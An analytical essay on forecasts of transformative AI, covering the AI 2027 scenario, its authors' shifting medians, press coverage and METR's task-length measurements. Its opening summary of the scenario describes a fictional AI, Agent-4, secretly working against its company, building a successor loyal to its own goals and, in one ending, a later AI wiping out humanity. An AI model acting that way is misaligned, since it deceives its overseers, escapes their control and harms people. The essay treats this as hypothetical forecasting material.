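# Timelines for transformative AI beyond 2027, and what they do to scenarios of AI takeoff

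## What is being dated, and what does "later than 2027" mean?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. Forecasters usually give them as probabilities spread over many years. The broadest milestone they try to date is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Much of the public argument since 2025 has focused on the year 2027 and on one document, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published in April 2025, *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes the following few years month by month, up to and beyond the arrival of AI far more capable than any human. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the group's material into a narrative.

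The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, are clumsy and unreliable. By early 2026 they code well enough to make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and speeds up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. The safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, each following a 6–4 vote. In one, the committee continues, and Agent-4 designs a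 successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. The successor is superintelligent by mid-2028, and in 2030 a later AI system wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee chooses to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off, builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with a small group of executives and officials in charge.

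The scenario's authors moved their dates back and then forward again. By November 2026, they once more expected a central milestone, AI that can take over the whole of AI research, to arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Many other forecasters did not, including the blogger thezvi, who put the chance somewhat below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

### The ladder of milestones

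People have long argued about when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive. The term roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ so much that two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different events. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), mostly drops the term and defines a series of narrower milestones, each with a test. The table describes them in plain words, starting with the Superhuman Coder from the earlier AI 2027 models.

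| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI that codes far more productively than a leading company's human staff | Working alone, it equals an AI company whose coders all match its best one, work 30 times faster and exist in 30 copies each |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, it matches the human coders working without AI |
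| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI researchers that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | It passes the AC test and, with 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up only of top researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States |
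| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

The step from coder to researcher is larger than it may look. A coder can build any experiment someone asks for, but a researcher also needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. In *AI 2027*, the enormous workforce of Agent-3 copies speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and the best people still choose experiments better than the AI. Agent-4 removes the second limit six months later.

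Even the group's own labels have changed meaning. In the models published alongside *AI 2027*, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the best researchers. A SAR forecast from late 2026 is therefore for an easier event than one from April 2025, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

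The same person can expect one of these milestones in 2027 and another years later. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI, their working definition of AGI, arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The forecaster who gave 35% expected full automation of AI research in 2027 but thought AGI would probably come later.

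### Capability, takeoff and economic effect

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. Forecasters estimate its length separately from its starting date. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years, which left a 40% chance that it would take longer. On those numbers, if the Automated Coder arrived at the end of 2027, superintelligence could follow in 2028, but it could easily come after 2030.

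In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland also disagreed with his own model, placing the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than it did and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He distrusted the model's early date for coding, and he thought its takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Describing his timelines only as "long" or "short" would leave out most of this.

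The economy changes on yet another schedule. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March 2027, but the public gets a smaller version in July. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by just 1% over the year, well within its historical range. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy around 2029. He added that he and other members of the team expected automation to go more slowly than that. Firms are often slow to adopt technology that already works.

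Transformative AI belongs with this economic question because it is defined by its effect on the world. The TED-AI test covers only what a system could do if a large company had three months to prepare it, so a system can pass before anyone has put it to work. A forecaster might therefore expect TED-AI in 2029 and transformative AI in the late 2030s without contradiction.

Economic statistics would also miss the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. thezvi lists the time until this point among the things people may mean by a timeline. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it comes around the end of December 2027, during a holiday season when output is soaring and politics are unusually friendly. The attack on humanity comes two and a half years later. If events went that way, a government that waited for mass unemployment before acting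 would act too late.

### The most likely year and the median

Even for a single milestone, one year is a poor summary of a forecast. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2026, gives these probabilities for the arrival of some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
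| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later | 45% | |

The mode is the single most likely year. Here it is 2027, provided that the last 45% is spread over the following decades with no more than 20% in any one year. The median is the date by which the total chance reaches 50%. That total is 45% at the end of 2028 and 55% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029, about halfway through if the chance is spread evenly over the year. Other percentiles work the same way with different thresholds. The 10th percentile is the end of 2026, and the 20th is the middle of 2027.

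In the table, this forecaster gives 2027 as the most likely single year for the milestone and also gives a 70% chance that it will come later than 2027.

The year in *AI 2027* was similarly its authors' modal year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note they added to the foreword in November 2025. Alexander had already told readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that about four outcomes in five would be slower. In the invented table, that point is the middle of 2027, which happens to be when AI passes the human level in his summary of the plot.

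After AI Futures Project revised its forecasts, it complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared its old mode with a newer figure of another kind, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Part of the confusion was that the group's model also produces a date that looks like a median but is actually the result of setting every input to its middle value. Finding the real median requires running the model many times with varied inputs, and the two results can differ a good deal.

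The authors' method probably also pushed the story towards early dates. They began at the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. Suppose a story has three independent steps, each of which takes one year with probability 50%, two years with probability 30% and five years with probability 20%. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a three-year story. But the chance of three one-year steps is only 12.5%. The most likely total is four years, and the median is six. Real steps are hardly independent, since whatever speeds up one may well speed up the next. This narrows the gap but seems unlikely to close it.

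### Why the late tail is so long

Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. Forecasts with this shape have a long right tail. One trivial reason for it is that a future milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late.

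Another reason is slower growth in the inputs to AI progress. In reply to a reader's question, AI Futures Project said that computing power and research staff grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a milestone needs between 10 and 10,000 times today's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and that effective compute grows tenfold a year for two years and then about 3.2-fold a year. Reaching 10 times today's level would take one year, 100 times two years, 1,000 times four years and 10,000 times six years. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement therefore shifts the date by one year at the early end of the range and two years at the late end.

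The rest of the tail comes from doubts about the models. The 90th percentile in Lifland's model was 2062, and he moved it to 2085 to account for what the model might have missed. Kokotajlo, whose dates were generally earlier, still gave a 6% chance that AGI would not exist in 2050. Extra probability in the tail makes the median later but doesn't change the most likely year, which is a large part of why the two differ.

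It also makes forecasts move later as time passes. If 2026 and 2027 go by without the milestone and the forecaster in the table learns nothing else, 70 of the original 100 points of probability remain. The new median is the year by which half of those, 35 points, have accumulated. The years 2028 and 2029 account for only 25, so the median moves from 2029 to 2030 or later. A later date in a revised forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI research has hit an obstacle.

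### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning that companies and governments do not choose to hold AI development back. This assumption does not exclude delays caused by shortages of chips, electricity or data, because nobody chooses those.

To turn this into a plain prediction, one has to account for the chance that somebody chooses to slow down. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Someone with these beliefs could say that SAR probably won't arrive in 2027, even though it probably would if nobody slowed down.

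The condition matters more than usual here because the forecasters hope it won't hold. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If that happened and 2027 ended without a SAR, their forecast would not have been wrong, nor would a sceptic who had expected a technical obstacle have been right. A small slowdown might hardly change the dates. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up a lead of a few months to rebuild its AI more safely, and superintelligence still arrives in April 2028.

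## What dates did the AI 2027 authors give, and how have they moved?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published a history of their forecasts. AI Futures Project compiled it in January 2026 and has revised its forecast dates three times since. Each date in the table is a median. The earlier rows have no date for the Automated Coder because the group only began forecasting it in December 2025.

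| Forecaster | When he gave the forecast | AGI | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | | |
| Kokotajlo | February to April 2025 | 2028 | | |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | End of 2029 | | |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | 2030 | | |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | |
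| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | | November 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | | | 2027 |
| Lifland | January 2024 | 2038 | | |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 | 2035 | | |
| Lifland | December 2024 | 2032 | | |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | | |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2033 | | |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2035 | | |
| Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 | Early 2032 | |
| Lifland | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 | |
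| Lifland | August 2026 | | January 2030 | About 2030 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | | | 2027 |

A year given without a month usually means the middle of that year, which is how the group plots its own record. Each AGI date for April 2026 is the man's previous median minus about a year and a half, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians earlier by about that much.

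The dates in the AGI column don't all refer to the same milestone. Kokotajlo's November 2023 date was for AI that could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The 2028 date he gave at publication was for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Lifland, who compiled the history, treats such milestones as close enough to the group's current definition of AGI to plot on one graph. That seems fair for a seven-year shift in a median, but a one-year difference between two rows may not mean much.

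Kokotajlo's largest change came years before *AI 2027*. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland reads as a median of very roughly 2070. By November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. His forecast had moved about forty years earlier in under three years, and no later change has exceeded a few years. Lifland started from 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who go into AI are inclined towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after AI systems did better than he had expected on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

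### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues began the first draft in January 2024, when his median for AGI was 2027, the year he was writing about. In a survey at a workshop for the scenario that month, Lifland gave 2038. Over the next fifteen months, Lifland came down to 2031 and Kokotajlo went up to 2028, narrowing the gap between them from eleven years to three. None of Lifland's recorded medians before publication was close to 2027.

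Kokotajlo changed his mind in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. He credited an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. It was based on AI's scores on tests of research engineering and the gaps between those tests and real work. He said he probably found it convincing because other events, such as slower gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), had already shaped his intuitions.

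Setting the story a year later would have meant a lot of rework. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written it one period at a time, scrapped the result and written it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They also tied many figures to particular years. In 2026, for example, their fictional company earns $35 billion and the world's AI uses 38 gigawatts of power. Scott Alexander gave two reasons on Astral Codex Ten for keeping the date. It was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, which makes it a defensible choice. He also wrote that it "would be annoying to change", which suggests that the year was partly left over from an early draft.

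Alexander's readers therefore knew on the first day that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that others on the team had later ones. People who went straight to the scenario could more easily miss this. In the introduction, the authors called the story their "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". In a box just before the chapters on 2027, they warned that the forecast was much less well grounded from that point on. But in the same box they described AI going, over the course of 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything, and called this "roughly our median guess", give or take a factor of five in speed.

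The authors seem to have meant the pace of the climb rather than the year it starts. The sentence is easy to misread because it puts "median" next to 2027. They did not add the note about their later medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### The "postponement" and who was right about it

That month Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still". He summarized his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

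Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University who had criticised the scenario from the start, treated this as a retraction. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* said that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. In Marcus's paraphrase, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, was furious at having been sold a bill of goods. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan would leave the government at the end of the month and had given no reason.

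The complaint that the authors had given policymakers a firm date is only partly fair. They had disclosed their later medians at launch, and Alexander had presented the story as a fast case. But they put a year in the title and left the caveat out of the foreword for months, so it's hard to blame officials for remembering the year. Kokotajlo's phrase "a bit longer" also somewhat understated the change, since his median had moved by about two years in seven months.

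Marcus said that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. If the decade ends with 2029, Kokotajlo's median of 2030 made that only just true, since he was close to fifty-fifty on the question. By April 2026 his median had moved earlier, to about the middle of 2029, so the claim no longer held. Marcus also stated as fact that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's post didn't support that, because a median of 2030 with a lot of uncertainty leaves plenty of probability for 2027 and 2028.

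Marcus's older objection has little to do with the date. In 2025 he argued that the AI 2027 story was conceivable, that events were far more likely to go some other way, and that the reasoning behind it was thin. The authors would accept the first two points, since they described their story as one of many possible futures. The third point is about their models, and changing the date doesn't settle it.

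A second round of coverage followed in January 2026, after the group published its newer forecasting model. Other papers, including the Irish Examiner, carried the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now put superintelligence in 2034. The authors replied with a list of errors, naming the outlets that had made each one.

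The best-founded item on that list is that the papers attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The model's website let visitors enter their own assumptions, but it showed Lifland's by default until after the articles came out. According to the authors, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's view. The Guardian's figure of "early 2030s" supports this, since it fits Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which was early 2032, better than Kokotajlo's, which was late 2029. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's November post but stopped just before the words "around 2030". A reader would have concluded that he expected AI to write code on its own after the date he actually gave for AGI.

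The website stated in its top left corner that the default dates used Lifland's settings. But Kokotajlo, the group's founder, was by far its best-known forecaster, so showing Lifland's dates first was likely to cause this mistake. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The authors are also right to object that their old most likely year was compared with a different kind of figure. That comparison, between 2027 and the early 2030s, suggests a delay of four years or more. The table shows that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Lifland's median for coding moved from 2030 at publication to early 2032. This slightly understates his change, because the first date was for the Superhuman Coder, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder used for the second. The authors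 conceded that they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently, which left journalists without the numbers for a proper comparison.

The delay was real but smaller than reported, and it was more than the passage of time without a breakthrough would explain. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away in January 2026. Lifland moved his forecast later in July 2025, after corrections to the first model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and again in November because of early results from the newer model. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many others had pushed their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

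The AI 2027 authors complained that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. had implied confidence in 2027. The complaint has mixed merit. It looks weak against the Guardian, at least judging by the reprint, which described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and noted that some of the team had longer timelines, although the framing of a rolled-back prediction undercut that caveat.

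Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. This matches neither of the scenario's two endings. In April 2027 the fictional company has had a superhuman coder for about a month, and superintelligence is still months away. Humanity dies in only one of the endings, in 2030. The magazine also gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's own date for superintelligence, probably because of the same mix-up with the website's default settings, although the authors' list did not attribute that error to Inc.

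### The return to 2027

The dates began to move earlier again within three months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's published December forecast was closer to mid-2032, so his shift may have been a few months larger. Their main reason was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

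The group cross-checked these dates against the scenario itself. It estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the story's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. The fictional company gets its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and the same calculation gives a date between May 2027 and January 2028. This check is rough because it assumes that the pace of the story's first year also holds for the stranger part that comes later.

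Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their August timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had moved about half a year earlier after they added two more ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Halstead expected the Automated Coder in January 2029. All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

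This small step moved Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone back into 2027, to November, eight months after the equivalent event in the scenario. The January headlines were therefore badly out of date by August, well before the announcement that attracted most of the attention.

That announcement came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by then. All the authors now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That was one to two years earlier than Kokotajlo's previous median, the end of 2028, and about three years earlier than Lifland's.

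The AI 2027 authors gave probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% for AGI before 2028, so at least one had a median no later than 2027 and at least one had a later median.

In August the same forecasters had written that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because their three methods agreed. A jump of three years within three months makes that confidence look misplaced, though it doesn't mean the new date fell outside what they had thought possible. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in June 2027 and its 90th in October 2070, and with a range that wide, one strong piece of evidence can move the median a long way. thezvi was less forgiving. He agreed with the direction of the change but thought people should have made a large part of it months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace. This criticism is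 partly fair, because Kokotajlo had seen an Anthropic survey by August in which employees estimated their coding speed-up at about fourfold on average, and he settled on a factor of two. But his caution was reasonable, since employees may overrate their own tools, whereas METR's report came from outsiders who had spent time inside the company.

The authors titled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This was an odd choice, because in January they had taken trouble to explain that they had never been confident in 2027. "After all" suggests that they had predicted 2027, withdrawn the prediction and then reinstated it, which is roughly the story they had accused the newspapers of telling. The title also leaves out the condition that nobody deliberately slows down.

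Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo's version of the line, in which he added that he was "scared, sad, and angry". The magazine handled the uncertainty better than most of the January coverage by setting his statement beside similar ones from other researchers and reporting that even most people worried about such risks thought the extreme ones were more likely a few years away than a few months. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, so outsiders could not check the estimate that had done most to bring the date back.

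## Can the date be read off the growing length of tasks that AI completes?

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, mainly because of METR's measurements of task length. The models that AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027* also started from these measurements. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling the measurements "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". They form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line gives a date when AI would handle a task that takes a person a year, which can be treated as the date for an automated coder. That date depends heavily on assumptions that the measurements can't settle.

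### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks typically take people. Length stands for difficulty here, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

The team first timed people with relevant expertise. No existing test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's abilities in 2019 and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025, so the team put three sets of tasks on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set has 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make some progress in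 eight hours. Some tasks take even longer. One is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any of them twice. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*.

Each AI then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as:

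chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 16% of tasks that take a person around 18 hours, which is eight times its 50% horizon.

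The 80% horizon matters more to anyone relying on the work, and it is much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about 10 months at the first ratio and 15 months at the second. Many jobs need better than 80% reliability. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but measuring it would take hundreds of varied tasks in each range of lengths and almost no scoring errors.

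### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon went from 2 seconds to about a working week in seven and a half years.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
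| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The top three figures come from METR's original tasks. Those from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, and the last comes from a November update. The January change raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR fixed a modelling error, lowering recent estimates by up to 20% and bringing Opus 4.6 down from 14.5 hours to about 12. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate that fix.

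From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later figures are close to four months. AI Futures Project used 4 to 4.5 months in April, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the November update, citing The Information.

Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it came from companies starting to train models to act as agents, and warned that this might be a one-time boost. In that case, growth would slow once the easy gains ran out. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

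Part of the speed-up may also come from using human time as the scale for difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose with length at almost all other lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

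Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every three months. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 3.7 months. The easy stretch may therefore explain some of the 89-day figure, but growth since February 2025 has still been almost twice as fast as the seven-month trend.

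The doubling time looks more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed, and it has to guess the times for tasks nobody finished. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons would be growing faster than measured.

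### The end of the scale

A test can locate an AI's 50% point only if it includes enough tasks that the AI fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The measured horizon then depends on a few long tasks, and one or two lucky successes can change it a lot. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that these tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

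On 20 November 2026, METR published results on new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Many of these tasks are much longer or more open-ended than the old ones, and METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. The exponential trend continued on work that a computer can check but not on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded them and found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

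These results support an older complaint about the graph. Witkin argued that the tasks were unrealistic, pointing to limitations METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, so none can depend much on taste. The AI never has to work with or against other agents, it rarely has to use a limited resource sparingly, and its mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin also thought METR had timed too few people and drawn too many of them from its own circle. Marcus objected to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. However, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Both positions seem partly right. Human time predicts success across the whole range from seconds to days, but Fithian's flat stretch shows that it can have almost no predictive value between 2 and 30 minutes.

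The objection that the tasks are unrealistic matters more for dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI can improve steeply on tidy tasks while doing much worse on real ones. He uses company data such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where agents completed an estimated 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. A forecaster can allow for this gap by requiring a very long horizon before counting coding as automated, but how long it should be is largely a guess.

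### From a trend to a date

An illustrative calculation shows how much the date depends on that guess and on the shape of the curve. Suppose that the best 80% horizon was 3 hours in May 2026 and that an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 667 times as long, or about 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 38 months, in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, it gets there after about 66 months, in late 2031.

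The doublings might also get quicker. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 4 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) / 0.1, or about 25 months. The horizon then reaches a year in mid-2028. The table shows the same calculation for two other requirements, which Jurkovic and Lifland used in their 2025 models.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | 7 months each | 4 months each | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
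|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 6.4 | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 | January 2028 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | Late 2031 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | Late 2033 | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

Errors in today's horizon matter much less than the choice between the columns, which can move the date by years. If the true starting point were 2.3 times lower, the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered, the four-month column would move by about five months. In the last column, raising the requirement 80-fold, from 250 hours to 20,000, adds only ten months, a peculiarity that was central to the dispute over the AI 2027 models.

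### The two models behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic, who also co-authored METR's paper, built two models to forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) will arrive. The simpler one, "time horizon extension", starts in early 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic judged that an SC would need a horizon of 1.5 months. Lifland chose ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

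The model then extends the horizon until it reaches the requirement. Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly a 40% to 45% chance to "superexponential" (faster-than-exponential) growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They gave a similar chance to a constant doubling time and the rest to a lengthening one. Once the horizon reaches the requirement, the model adds a few months for the new coder to become cheap and fast enough.

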